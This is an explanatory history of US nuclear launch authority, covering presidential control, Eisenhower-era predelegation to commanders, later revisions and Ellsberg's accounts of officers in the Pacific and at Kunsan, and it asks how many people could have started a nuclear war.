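# Predelegated launch authority and the number of people who could have started a nuclear war

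## What does it take to start a nuclear war, and who is supposed to decide?

Nuclear launch authority is the recognised right to order the use of a nuclear weapon. In the United States it belongs to the president, and elsewhere to a head of state or government, sometimes acting with a few colleagues. During the Cold War, more people could have used nuclear weapons. American presidents authorised certain commanders in advance to use them if a major attack came and they could not reach the president in time. People of much lower rank also had charge of weapons they could physically have fired without an order.

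Public counts of nuclear danger rarely get down to individual people. They usually count states. *World nuclear forces* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists nine with nuclear weapons: Britain, China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Together they held about 12,187 weapons at the start of 2026, with 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on ballistic missiles at high alert. But it is people who give and carry out launch orders, and the number of states doesn't show how many people that involves.

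The number of people who could have started a nuclear war matters because some estimates of the risk of catastrophe, including some about artificial intelligence, multiply the risk from each actor by the number of actors. If a great many people could have used a nuclear weapon and none did so without orders, either the risk from each was very small or the multiplication leaves something out.

A nuclear war takes more than one explosion. The political scientist Peter Feaver told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee only that a single detonation "might trigger an escalatory spiral" (Feaver (2017), *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*). A count of people who could have started a nuclear war is therefore a count of people who could have caused the first explosion, and nobody knows how often a war would have followed.

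### Authority, capability and occasion

A person could cause that first explosion in two ways. He could have launch authority, so that others would fire the weapon for him, or he could have the physical capability to fire one with what is at hand, whether or not anyone allows it. Either way, he also needs an occasion, meaning circumstances in which he would go ahead.

The authority to use nuclear weapons and the ability to use them are separated more often than one might expect. The president has the authority but no weapon, while a missile officer whose equipment is unlocked has a weapon, or shares control of one, without the authority to launch it. President Clinton reportedly lost the card that would have identified him to the Pentagon, and it was missing for months. During that time he still had full authority but lacked the usual means of using it.

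Occasion is the hardest of the three to count because it depends on a person's beliefs and character. For a launch crew, the expected occasion is a valid order. For a president, it might be a warning of incoming missiles, and such warnings can be false. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly told the whole state to take shelter from a ballistic missile, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a text message withdrawing the alert. The military had seen no missile and nobody came near to launching anything, but an employee with neither authority nor a weapon had made it look, at least to the public, as if there was an occasion to launch.

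### How an order reaches a crew

The American system is the best documented. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces a launch order through it from start to finish.

If an enemy launches missiles, satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines, and ground stations pass the data to the North American air defence command in Colorado, Strategic Command in Omaha (which runs the nuclear forces), and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Officers there judge how reliable the warning is and bring increasingly senior people into a conference call. The president usually joins last, but they bring him in at once if the attack looks massive. Land-based missiles from Russia take about 25 minutes to arrive, and the Union of Concerned Scientists estimates in *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* that about 10 of those minutes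 would be left for a decision.

A military aide stays near the president with a briefcase, the "football", which holds a book of prepared strike options and communications equipment. The president picks an option, or asks for something else, and reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". People often call this card "the nuclear codes", but it only proves that the caller is the president and doesn't arm any weapons. Staff at the Pentagon centre then turn his choice into an emergency action message, the authenticated order that tells American nuclear crews to fire. The message is reportedly only about 150 characters long and contains the strike plan, the launch time, codes to authenticate the order and codes to unlock the missiles. The staff could send it within a minute of his decision.

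Each crew opens a safe and compares the message with a sealed card. On a submarine, the captain and his executive officer take out a key for the fire-control system, and launching reportedly takes four officers and about 15 minutes. Land-based missiles can launch two minutes after the order arrives. A squadron of 50 missiles has five crews of two officers. Each crew votes to launch by turning its keys together, and two votes are enough. Knight-Boyle points out that six of the ten officers could refuse and the missiles would still launch, which is true if the six make up three whole crews. Four refusals would stop the launch if they came from four different crews, since only one crew could then vote.

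In 1962 President Kennedy was unsure whether he could order a nuclear strike without first consulting the secretary of defense or the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. His military advisers told him that he could. *NC3 Decision Making* (Wellerstein, 2019) reports that William Perry, a former secretary of defense, has since confirmed that the secretary's role is advisory and that a determined president could bypass him.

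General Robert Kehler, who once led Strategic Command, is less worried. He told Knight-Boyle that officers who received an unexpected order would ask questions, and that the law obliges them to refuse an illegal one. The historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that this would help much. In *The President and the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2016), he notes that crews drill for speed and that the Air Force dismissed Major Harold Hering after he asked, in 1973, how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. Kehler's safeguard also depends entirely on senior officers, because officers in an underground launch centre have almost no way to tell why an order came and so cannot judge whether it is lawful. This disagreement matters less for counting who could have started a nuclear war, since being able to block a strike does not give an officer the power to begin one.

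### How the decision came to the president

No rule of this kind existed when the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The directive of 25 July 1945 told General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the strategic air forces, to drop the first bomb on one of four named cities as soon after about 3 August as the weather allowed. It also told him to drop additional bombs as soon as they were ready, so he needed no new permission for Nagasaki. General Leslie Groves, head of the atomic bomb project, drafted the directive, and the secretary of war and the Army chief of staff approved it. President Truman knew of the plan and did not stop it. Groves later called Truman's part "one of noninterference", and Wellerstein argues in *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025) that Truman took no part in the decision. The only two nuclear attacks in history were both carried out under an order issued beforehand,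 and officers in the field chose the day and which of the listed targets to bomb.

That changed on 10 August, the day after Nagasaki. Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready for the first good weather after 17 or 18 August. George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, wrote on the memorandum that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet the same day that he had stopped the atomic bombing, and the commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, wrote in his diary that the president found the thought of killing another 100,000 people too horrible. A Japanese offer of surrender had arrived that morning, which probably also influenced his decision. Presidential control began as a way to prevent further use, and the argument that one person can answer an attack faster than a committee came later.

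For the next few years Truman relied on custody, the physical possession of a weapon or its nuclear parts. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the weapons to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, but allowed the president to direct their delivery to the armed forces. Truman later announced that "by law" only the president could authorise the bomb's use. This overstated the Act, which, as Wellerstein observes, covers the transfer of weapons but not their use. The gap hardly mattered in practice, because the military held only the non-nuclear parts of the bombs and could not use them without the nuclear cores, which civilians kept.

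Custody mattered so much because the early bombs had no locks, and anyone who held a complete one could set it off. In July 1948, with the Soviet Union blockading Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal pressed Truman to hand the weapons over to the military. Truman replied that he did not propose "to have some dashing lieutenant colonel decide" when to drop one. A week later he told a meeting of officials that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", since it killed women, children and unarmed people, and he kept the weapons in civilian custody.

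Formally, the question was still open. In May 1948 Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the Army, had asked who in the government could authorise an atomic attack, naming the Joint Chiefs acting "on their own initiative" as one possibility. A State Department official replied that he could not see the decision lying with anyone except the president, the National Security Council and the Joint Chiefs, which left unclear whether the president alone would decide. Wellerstein's documentary website, President and the Bomb, reproduces both exchanges in its entry on the policy paper that followed, *NSC-30, "United States Policy on Atomic Warfare"*.

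The National Security Council settled who would decide that September. Paragraph 13 of NSC-30 left the decision to use atomic weapons in war to the Chief Executive, "when he considers such decision to be required". NSC-30 told the military to plan for atomic war but deliberately left open whether or when the country would fight one. It also called it unwise to prescribe the use of any weapon before a war had taken shape, because "a prescription preceding diagnosis could invite disaster". But it did not bar a president from deciding in advance and leaving his decision with someone else, as Eisenhower did within a decade.

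### The always/never dilemma

A president might give away the power that Truman had guarded so closely because of what Feaver calls the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always work when a legitimate authority orders their use, because an enemy who thinks he can paralyse them has a reason to strike first. They must also never go off by accident or without authority. Feaver told the Senate committee that measures which help with one of these aims can damage the other. For example, a lock that opens only with a code from Washington stops a rogue officer, but it also stops a loyal one if Washington has been destroyed. The system has then, in Feaver's phrase, failed "impotent", when its designers wanted it to fail safe.

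Sole presidential authority does much to ensure that nuclear weapons are "never" used without authorization, but it makes it less certain that they can "always" be used when needed. If only the president can give the order, an attacker who kills him first may prevent retaliation without destroying any missiles. Submarines reduce the risk of losing the weapons, but they don't solve this problem. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued, reasonably, that submarines at sea would survive a Russian first strike and could retaliate hours or days later, so no president has to decide in ten minutes. But a surviving submarine would still need an order from someone alive and authorized to give it, and a way to receive that order.

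A government can protect itself by arranging for successors. Burr (2025), an analyst at the National Security Archive, records that the vice president has also had a football since the Carter administration. A government can also build command posts that are hard to destroy, such as aircraft. A third option is predelegation, which gives commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons only if stated conditions are met. An attacker then has to find and kill every holder of the authority, and may not know who they all are. The risk is that a holder may use a weapon when he should not, perhaps because, as Feaver put it, he is "confused in the fog of battle".

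The appeal of that bargain depends heavily on equipment. In the late 1940s Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force, expected to need 40 to 45 days to go to war, so a delay in reaching the president would not have mattered. By 1957 that had fallen to two hours, Soviet bombers could reach American territory, and the country had little early warning and no efficient way to send its forces a nuclear order. Authority later returned to the president, which Knight-Boyle links partly to better warning and communications. On this account, the number of people with authority depended at least as much on technology as on how far anyone trusted generals.

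Written rules are an imperfect guide to who could have started a nuclear war. Feaver described a "paradox of control" in which the more tightly senior commanders restrict their subordinates, the more reason the subordinates have to find ways round the restrictions so that they can do their jobs. The senior commanders may not hear of it. A count of only the people whom the regulations empowered will therefore probably be a little too low.

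### Four classes of people

The people who could have started a nuclear war fall into four classes.

1. Those who may order use at any time. In the United States this is the president, or his successor if he dies.
2. Those who may order use if stated conditions hold. These are the commanders with predelegated authority, together with any officers below them to whom they have passed it on, a step known as sub-delegation.
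3. Those who could fire a weapon alone without permission. Such a person has a working weapon within reach, and neither a lock nor a colleague stands in the way.
4. Small groups who could fire a weapon together without permission, such as a crew whose members all agree to do it.

One person can belong to more than one class. A general with conditional authority usually has no weapon under his direct control and depends on crews to accept his order as genuine, but an officer with both the authority and a weapon could either give the order or fire the weapon himself. The holder of conditional authority judges for himself whether the conditions are met. They don't physically prevent him from acting, and a convincing false report of an attack could persuade him as well as a true one.

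The two-person rule often determines whether someone could start a nuclear war alone or only as part of a group. It requires a second qualified person to take part whenever anyone handles or fires a weapon. The rule applies to crews and commanders but, as Wellerstein notes, has never applied to the president's own decision. Where it works, the people it covers could still act together, but not alone. A coded lock prevents them from doing either, provided the code is kept elsewhere.

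Groups are hard to count because they can share members. Suppose the ten officers in the missile squadron already had the unlocking codes, which today reach them only with the order. Any two of the five crews could then launch. There are ten possible pairs of crews, but at most two pairs could act without sharing a crew. The squadron therefore adds ten to a count of people, ten to a count of possible conspiracies, and two to a count of separate groups. Anyone who multiplies a risk by "the number of actors" has to say which count they mean.

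## Which American commanders were given authority in advance?

President Eisenhower first gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in 1956, to defend the United States against bombers. By the end of 1959 he had extended it to the heads of the main American commands at home and overseas, including Strategic Air Command, the European Command and the Atlantic Command. In some cases these commanders could have answered a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons.

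Historians had almost no documents on the subject until 1998, when the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, published *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority*. That publication and later releases give a fair picture of what presidents approved up to 1968, although censors cut many passages. Very little is public about the years since.

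### Nuclear weapons against bombers

The idea of giving commanders authority in advance came from air defence. In February 1955 a panel of scientists and engineers led by James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised President Eisenhower on how to meet a surprise attack. Bombers were hard to hit because they flew high and fast, but a nuclear warhead could miss by some distance and still destroy one. The panel wanted such warheads to become the main armament of American air defence. It also wanted the military to have "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads", since there might be no time to find Eisenhower once radar had picked up the bombers. It saw little danger to people below, because the warheads were small and would explode at high altitude.

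At a National Security Council meeting in February 1956, Eisenhower asked his colleagues to imagine a commander whose radar shows enemy bombers about to attack. "Does he not use every weapon at hand to defend himself and his forces?" he asked, as quoted by Knight-Boyle.

In March Eisenhower adopted NSC 5602/1, a statement of basic national security policy. Paragraph 11 made it policy to treat nuclear weapons as part of the ordinary arsenal and to use them "as authorized by the President". Wellerstein's website, President and the Bomb, reproduces the sentence that Eisenhower then added: "Such authorization as may be given in advance will be determined by the President." This established that a president could authorize the use of nuclear weapons before a war began, though it did not itself give any commander that authority.

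President Eisenhower first gave commanders this authority in April 1956. His "Authorization for the Expenditure of Atomic Weapons in Air Defense" ("expenditure" was military language for use) covered the United States, its territories and the air defence zones off its coasts. Detailed procedures followed in December, and the first weapon they applied to, an air-to-air rocket called the Genie, entered service on 1 January 1957. By 1961, air-defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal, according to research by the historian Christopher Bright presented in *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (National Security Archive, 2010).

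The administration meant to keep the authority secret, but General Earle Partridge, the air-defence commander, described it to *U.S. News and World Report* in September 1957. He said the president had approved the use of any weapon against a hostile aircraft "without reference to anybody", although Partridge expected to be on the phone to people at the time. The Pentagon had cleared the interview, and hardly anyone reacted until the *New York Times* cited it a year later. The Pentagon then issued stricter rules on what officers could say in public.

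### The authorization of May 1957

On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower approved a much wider "Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons". James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, summarised it the following year in a *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*. The 1957 authorization added defence against attack from the sea, defence of American forces abroad against Soviet or Chinese attack, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. The authority could extend only as far down as the commanders of numbered field armies, fleets and air forces.

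An earlier version, the February 1957 draft of *"Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons"*, ruled out using nuclear weapons against minor attacks or to defend minor forces (Wellerstein 2020). A commander could use only the size and number of weapons he needed, and he had to report to the president immediately. Wellerstein still considers the conditions very broad, because they would have applied to a hostile attack almost anywhere.

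Lay's memorandum suggests that Eisenhower gave his commanders this authority later than 1957, the year reported in *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* (*Los Angeles Times*, 1998). The authorization was not to take effect until the Pentagon had written implementing instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and the president had approved them. That took until 1959, and in the meantime only the air-defence authority was in force.

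### What the instructions allowed

The implementing instructions run to 23 pages, and officials revised them between 28 January 1959 and 12 May 1960. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, lists the attacks that could lead a commander to use nuclear weapons:

- a submarine launches missiles at the United States;
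- missiles, bombers or other aircraft attack a major American force;
- Soviet or Chinese forces make a major assault on an area abroad that major American forces occupy;
- an enemy makes a nuclear attack on the United States itself.

Commanders could use their advance authority in response to an attack on American forces overseas only if the enemy evidently intended to make those forces "militarily ineffective", a phrase the National Security Archive (2001) quotes from the text. In every case, the situation also had to be too urgent to wait for a decision from the president or someone entitled to act for him.

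The Joint Chiefs drew up a separate order for each commander. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the order for the head of Strategic Air Command, calls those who held the authority "Authorizing Commanders". Their authority was "effective only until it is possible to communicate with the President" or his stand-in. The head of Strategic Air Command could use nuclear weapons to defend the country against attack from the sea, to defend American forces abroad and to retaliate for a nuclear attack on the United States. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe* authorized the European commander to use them for the last two purposes.

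According to the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, if the Atlantic commander heard nothing from Washington, he had to try every possible means of communication, all of which he was to identify in advance. He could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States" only after establishing that communication was impossible. The Joint Chiefs presumably meant this as a restraint, since a single dead telephone line would not be enough. But it also let him treat silence as evidence of an attack, when a bad enough communications failure could have caused it. The censored passages may have required further proof. The order also had him warn bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets, which left some chance of correcting a mistake.

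In some circumstances, the American commander in Europe had the authority to use nuclear weapons even if the enemy had not. Burr gives the example of Warsaw Pact armies, the forces of the Soviet Union and its allies, suddenly invading West Germany and overwhelming the American troops there with conventional weapons.

According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, Eisenhower asked at a meeting on 19 December 1958 whether the predelegation instructions applied only if the enemy had used nuclear weapons. His national security assistant, Gordon Gray, replied that they covered any attack, "nuclear or non-nuclear", that threatened to destroy American forces overseas. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, added that commanders could pursue the attackers into any territory, but into the Soviet Union only if the United States itself had been attacked.

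### Eisenhower's attempts to limit the risk

Eisenhower worked on the wording of the instructions for more than two years. In June 1958 he objected to an early draft, arguing that giving the authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", but conceded that the need for speed might require "greater delegation". Secretary of State John Foster Dulles worried more that the allies might restrict American nuclear weapons on their soil, or even expel American forces, if they learned of the instructions. Eisenhower answered that only six or seven top commanders would read them, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

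The next draft still had problems. It defined an attack as an assault large enough to be "an immediate and vital military threat" to the country or its major forces, but one of its examples was a single submarine trying to enter a major American port underwater. It also let commanders assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack was Soviet or Chinese. Lay asked whether, during fighting in the Middle East, the submarine or aircraft might instead belong to a country in the region.

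Eisenhower had similar doubts at the December meeting. He asked whether, if an enemy submarine put two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, the commander would decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of the fleet. He recalled the 1937 sinking of the *Panay*, an American gunboat, by Japanese aircraft in China as the sort of incident he did not want turned into something much larger. Quarles assured him that the paper set out only principles and that each commander's own instructions would deal with such cases. Eisenhower kept the paper for further study and did not approve it that day.

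At the same meeting he approved a plan to disperse more nuclear weapons to the forces, but complained of an "increasing lack of control" over them. General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that weapons stored elsewhere might not reach a commander in time. Dispersal made the advance authority easier to use because it put weapons within reach of the forces whose commanders held it.

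A fuller text of the same record, published by the National Security Archive later in 1998, shows that Eisenhower also worried about sub-delegation. He did not want the authority to reach someone like the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe without specific presidential approval, although his 1957 authorization allowed for commanders at that level. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who looked into nuclear control in the Pacific, later concluded that the authority had gone further down the chain of command than Eisenhower intended.

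In November 1959 Eisenhower was still concerned that the instructions might seem to be "giving license" to use nuclear weapons. He asked Thomas Gates, then the deputy secretary of defense, to meet the commanders and make sure they all understood the instructions the same way. He insisted that before retaliating, a commander know for a fact that a nuclear attack on the United States had happened. The final orders also required each commander to ensure that he did not assume the authority "through accident or misinformation".

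These precautions depended heavily on the commanders' judgement. Burr thinks Eisenhower had great confidence in them. But an order not to act on misinformation helps only if the commander can check reports independently.

### Kennedy keeps the instructions

Shortly before John Kennedy took office in January 1961, an Eisenhower aide showed him a booklet with information on the instructions (Burr, 2025). Ten days into the new administration, the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him in writing about what the instructions allowed. If Soviet forces made a large move while a subordinate commander was out of touch with the president, that commander might decide by himself to "start the thermonuclear holocaust". Kennedy left the instructions in force through the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

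During the Cuban crisis General John Gerhart, who headed the joint American and Canadian air defence command, asked the Joint Chiefs whether he could still use his advance authority to fire nuclear weapons against bombers from Cuba. The rules for Florida allowed only conventional explosives. The Chiefs told him to keep the defence there non-nuclear unless a "pattern of actions elsewhere" pointed to a wider attack. Gerhart had also pointed out that most of his Nike-Hercules anti-aircraft batteries had no conventional warheads. An Army general checked and found that this was largely true, with just two conventional warheads at each of 34 sites. The unit on its way to Florida did carry conventional warheads, but in most other places a commander who held back his nuclear warheads would have had little else to fire.

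Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, turned against predelegation. In January 1963 he told other officials that it was "not in the US interest", because a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. He thought only the president should decide how to respond. Even so, in March 1964 he recommended that Lyndon Johnson approve an updated version of the instructions.

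### Johnson and "Furtherance"

Johnson approved the updated instructions, now code-named "Furtherance", on 26 March 1964, on the understanding that they were "basically the same" as Eisenhower's. An aide's notes from a briefing that month show that power would pass to McNamara if commanders could not reach the president or vice president. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, points out that this was not the legal order of succession. The vice presidency was vacant at the time, so the Speaker of the House was next in line. A commander whose authority ended when he reached the president's successor therefore needed to know whom the government would treat as the successor.

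The issue came up in that year's election, when the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, spoke publicly about commanders with advance authority and Johnson denied that any existed. On 22 September Bundy advised Johnson to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record. On 23 September Bundy set out the rules for Johnson in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964). The rules covered four situations.

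| Situation | Duty to contact the president | Permitted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States from air or space | None, if the delay would let the attack through | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack on the United States from the sea | None, if the delay would let the attack through | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the United States, calling for retaliation | Every effort | The Soviet Union |
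| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | Every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" | The attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

Commanders had the most freedom to use nuclear weapons where they were least likely to kill civilians. Bundy attributed this to Eisenhower's belief that using a nuclear weapon was much less serious when it would hit only military forces. But the commander at sea had the least obligation to telephone before using a nuclear weapon, even though an explosion over the ocean could still have led to a wider war.

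The next known revision came at the end of Johnson's presidency. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968) lists three changes that Clark Clifford, McNamara's successor, proposed on 14 October 1968. The existing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States was attacked. The new orders would allow the response to target only one country and to be limited, since the attack might be an accident. The existing plan also called for a nuclear response to a conventional attack, and commanders would now respond with conventional weapons instead. Finally, commanders would receive a second document, a reference paper on nuclear agreements with foreign governments. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, called the revision essential and said of the existing orders, "This was dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed, and Johnson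 approved the changes the next day.

Burr reads the old orders as requiring a full-scale nuclear strike even after a conventional attack. The notes don't quite support this, because Clifford raised the full response and the response to conventional attacks as separate points. Burr's reading also conflicts with Bundy's summary, which said that a commander responding to an assault overseas could not strike the Soviet Union, and which did not mention China when describing retaliation for an attack on the United States. The orders may have changed between the summary and the notes, since officials exchanged papers about them from 1965 to 1967. At the least, until late 1968 a conventional attack could have led to a nuclear response, and a small or accidental attack on the United States could have led to a full-scale one.

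The revision reduced the occasions for using nuclear weapons but did not abolish the authority, and the air-defence authority of 1956 stayed in force. The new papers also let "personal authority" pass to someone else if the head of air defence, Strategic Air Command, the Pacific Command or the European Command became unavailable. The number of people who might have held the authority was therefore larger than the number of commanders who received the instructions.

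### What is known about predelegation today

When Johnson left office, his staff passed the Furtherance papers to Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser. The available records don't show whether Nixon changed the policy. Research by Bruce Blair of the Brookings Institution indicates that some form of predelegation lasted at least until the late 1980s.

Knight-Boyle concludes that presidents gradually withdrew all of the authority. The last commander to hold it formally appears to have been the air defence commander, who could use low-yield nuclear weapons under severe restrictions until 1992. According to Bright, the last nuclear air-defence weapons were retired in 1986, so this authority may have remained in force for six years after the weapons it was written for were gone. General Kehler, the former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials came to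 see that "the risks outweighed the benefits".

Other evidence on whether predelegation continued is less clear. In 1998 an official of President Clinton's National Security Council declined to comment, but other sources told the Los Angeles Times that some elements of predelegation still existed. In 2001 the Defense Department apparently opposed releasing Eisenhower's instructions in full because parts of them related to war plans still in effect. Burr wrote in 2012 that it was not publicly known whether predelegation survived or whether plans to protect the president's successors had replaced it.

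The Defense Department's 2024 report on nuclear strategy reaffirmed that the president is the "sole authority" for nuclear use. That doesn't rule out predelegation, since Eisenhower also regarded the decision as his alone and still gave some commanders authority in advance. Probably no commander has such authority today. The main reason to believe this is that Kehler was in a position to know, but no public document confirms it.

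The government guarded the subject closely for decades. Despite Partridge's interview, the wider instructions did not become public until the early 1980s, when the historian David Rosenberg mentioned them in print. Requests for the text began in 1989, and the National Security Archive obtained most of it in 2001 after repeated appeals. When the State Department first published its *Notes of Meeting* from October 1968, censors removed all three of Clifford's changes but left Rostow's remark that the old arrangement was dangerous.

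The Joint Chiefs' orders of 1959, as released, are incomplete, and a line drawn across each page suggests that other versions may have replaced them. They are good evidence of what Eisenhower meant to allow, but the commanders may have had different texts.

### Why did civilian leaders accept less control?

The political scientist Peter Roman asked in "Ike's Hair Trigger", a 1998 study of Eisenhower's policy, why civilian leaders had "willingly reduced their control" over something so important and accepted the added danger. Burr, who considered the question still open in 2001, finds part of an answer in Eisenhower's view of deterrence. American and NATO plans already relied on using nuclear weapons early in a major European war. Eisenhower believed that Soviet leaders would not choose to destroy themselves, so he did not expect any commander to face the attack that would bring the instructions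 into effect.

This better explains why Eisenhower tolerated the risk than why he took it. A threat deters only an enemy who knows or suspects that it exists, and he kept everything except the air-defence authority secret. Soviet planners may have guessed that American generals had such orders, but he did not try to tell them. His more practical reason was the "always" side of the always/never dilemma, that the country "could not be caught by surprise", as a document quoted by Burr puts it.

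The instructions were also meant to restrain commanders. An officer with nuclear weapons whose army was about to be destroyed might have used them even without permission. Eisenhower seems to have expected this, judging by his question about the man watching his radar. Written rules could at least forbid that officer to attack the Soviet Union, and the National Security Archive argues that presidents hoped this would keep a battle in Europe from becoming a general nuclear war. We don't know whether Soviet leaders would have accepted such a limit, and it did not fit well with the first American war plans, which called for a massive opening strike.

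Confidence that the Soviet Union would not attack deliberately did not protect against an accident or a false report. McNamara raised that danger in 1963, but the government took more than five years to change the orders.

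## How far down the ranks did the authority reach in practice?

Released documents confirm advance authority for the heads of the main American commands and for hardly anyone below them. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied the control of nuclear weapons in the Pacific at the time, said in practice it extended to a fleet commander and to other officers at lower levels. He also met an Air Force major in South Korea who had no such authority but said he would send up his nuclear-armed aircraft without an order. If Ellsberg was right, many more people could have started a nuclear war than the six or seven commanders Eisenhower had in mind. But he is the only witness for most of what he reported about the lower ranks.

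### Ellsberg's inquiries in the Pacific

Ellsberg became famous in 1971 for giving the press the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Around 1960 he was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the Air Force, and advised the Defense Department on nuclear war plans and the control of nuclear weapons. As part of a study for Admiral Harry Felt, who ran the Pacific Command from Hawaii, he visited bases to ask officers what they would do in an emergency.

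In his 2017 memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, Ellsberg describes an authorisation from Eisenhower that let Felt use nuclear weapons on his own authority if he lost contact with Washington in an emergency. By Ellsberg's account, unreliable long-distance radio cut that contact for part of a typical day. Felt had given similar authority to the commander of the Seventh Fleet, the Navy's main force in the western Pacific, and officers further down had made similar arrangements.

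The 1959 instructions for advance authority, as quoted by the Los Angeles Times, dealt with a nuclear attack after which "immediate communications have become impossible" between the president and defence officials. In the Pacific, bad radio conditions could cut off communications even when there was no attack. A commander who lost contact was not entitled to use nuclear weapons unless he was also responding to an attack, but he had lost his best means of finding out whether a reported attack was real.

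If the link between Washington and Hawaii were down for two hours a day, a figure invented for illustration, Felt would be out of touch at the start of one emergency in twelve, even without enemy damage. If the link from Hawaii to the fleet failed just as often, and independently, the fleet commander would be cut off from the president in about one emergency in six. Each extra link between the president and a commander makes it more likely that the commander will have to decide alone.

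Felt may not have broken any rule by passing the authority on, since Eisenhower's 1957 authorisation extended to the commanders of numbered fleets. But Eisenhower later wanted to approve such delegations himself, as he said of the Seventh Army in Europe. Nobody has produced a document in which he approved delegation to the Seventh Fleet.

The final orders of 1959 might show what Eisenhower allowed, but censors have cut the most relevant passage. In the Joint Chiefs' order to the Atlantic commander, published by the State Department, a paragraph headed "Operational limitations" is cut off after "The delegation of authority to expend nuclear weapons for". The missing words may limit either the commander's power to pass on his authority or the authority he received. In 1998 the National Security Archive published the orders to the Atlantic, European and Strategic Air commanders, but not Felt's.

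Secrecy is a reason to doubt that the authority spread widely. The top commanders were not to show anyone their instructions, and officers who did not know about the authority could not have used it. But Felt could have given the Seventh Fleet an order of his own without showing anyone the president's text. More people may also have known about the instructions than Eisenhower first intended. The final arrangements limited that knowledge to "a restricted group of people", and Burr notes that details of the group's membership are still classified.

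### The major at Kunsan

Ellsberg's best-known example is the major in command of Kunsan, an airfield in South Korea, whom he questioned in 1960. He described the case at a news conference in San Francisco, and the New Zealand newspaper The Press reported it in *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* (1977). The major had 12 aircraft, each carrying a 1.1-megaton bomb, equal to 1.1 million tons of conventional explosive. According to Ellsberg, the major believed he could order them to attack Russian and Chinese targets.

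Ellsberg told the story at greater length about forty years later, in an interview with The Real News Network. In this version, the major had ten aircraft, each with a single pilot. Even ten would have carried 11 megatons, more than five times the roughly two million tons of bombs that Ellsberg said the United States dropped in the Second World War.

At most bases, a commander who received warning of an attack could get his aircraft into the air before bombs hit the runway. The pilots would fly to a meeting point and circle there, going on to their targets only if they received an order to attack. The Air Force called this "positive control", or "fail-safe", because pilots who heard nothing were supposed to come home.

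The major's orders forbade him to launch the aircraft on warning under any circumstances, because Kunsan was so close to enemy territory. He told Ellsberg that he would do it anyway if he thought they were in danger, because protecting his own men was a fundamental rule of war. The aircraft could be out of radio contact with him within minutes.

Ellsberg asked what would happen if the alarm turned out to be false and no order came. The major thought the pilots would come back, then added, "Most of them." He said that if one pilot broke away and went to his target, the others "might as well all go". He agreed that a false alarm could set off the whole sequence.

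That sequence involves two acts of disobedience. The major would have broken his orders by getting the aircraft into the air, though he meant only to save them. A nuclear attack would then have required at least one pilot to fly on without an order. The pilot might not have seen this as disobedience. He would have just taken off because of an alarm, he could no longer hear his base, and he might have concluded that it had been destroyed.

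*The Press* reported in 1977 that Ellsberg had said commanders down to the rank of major had presidential authority to order a nuclear attack. In the later interview's account, however, both he and the major knew that the orders forbade even a protective take-off. The later account is much more detailed and is probably closer to what Ellsberg heard, since a short newspaper item could easily have confused what the major was allowed to do with what he thought he would do. No known document gave a major authority to use nuclear weapons.

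The major therefore was not one of the officers with conditional authority. He could not drop a bomb himself, but he commanded pilots who could. They would take off when he told them to, and each would then be alone with a weapon that had no coded lock. If the story is true, Kunsan adds ten or twelve pilots to the number of people who could have caused a nuclear explosion, as well as an officer who could have given them the opportunity.

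Ellsberg also said that a mistaken order to attack could not have been reversed. In the Pacific and in Strategic Air Command, he found no authenticated signal to call aircraft back once they had received a valid order to go. The official reason was that the Russians might learn the signal and use it to stop an American attack. Air Force officers told him their real worry was that a president might lose his nerve, or accept a Soviet surrender, while the bombers were on their way.

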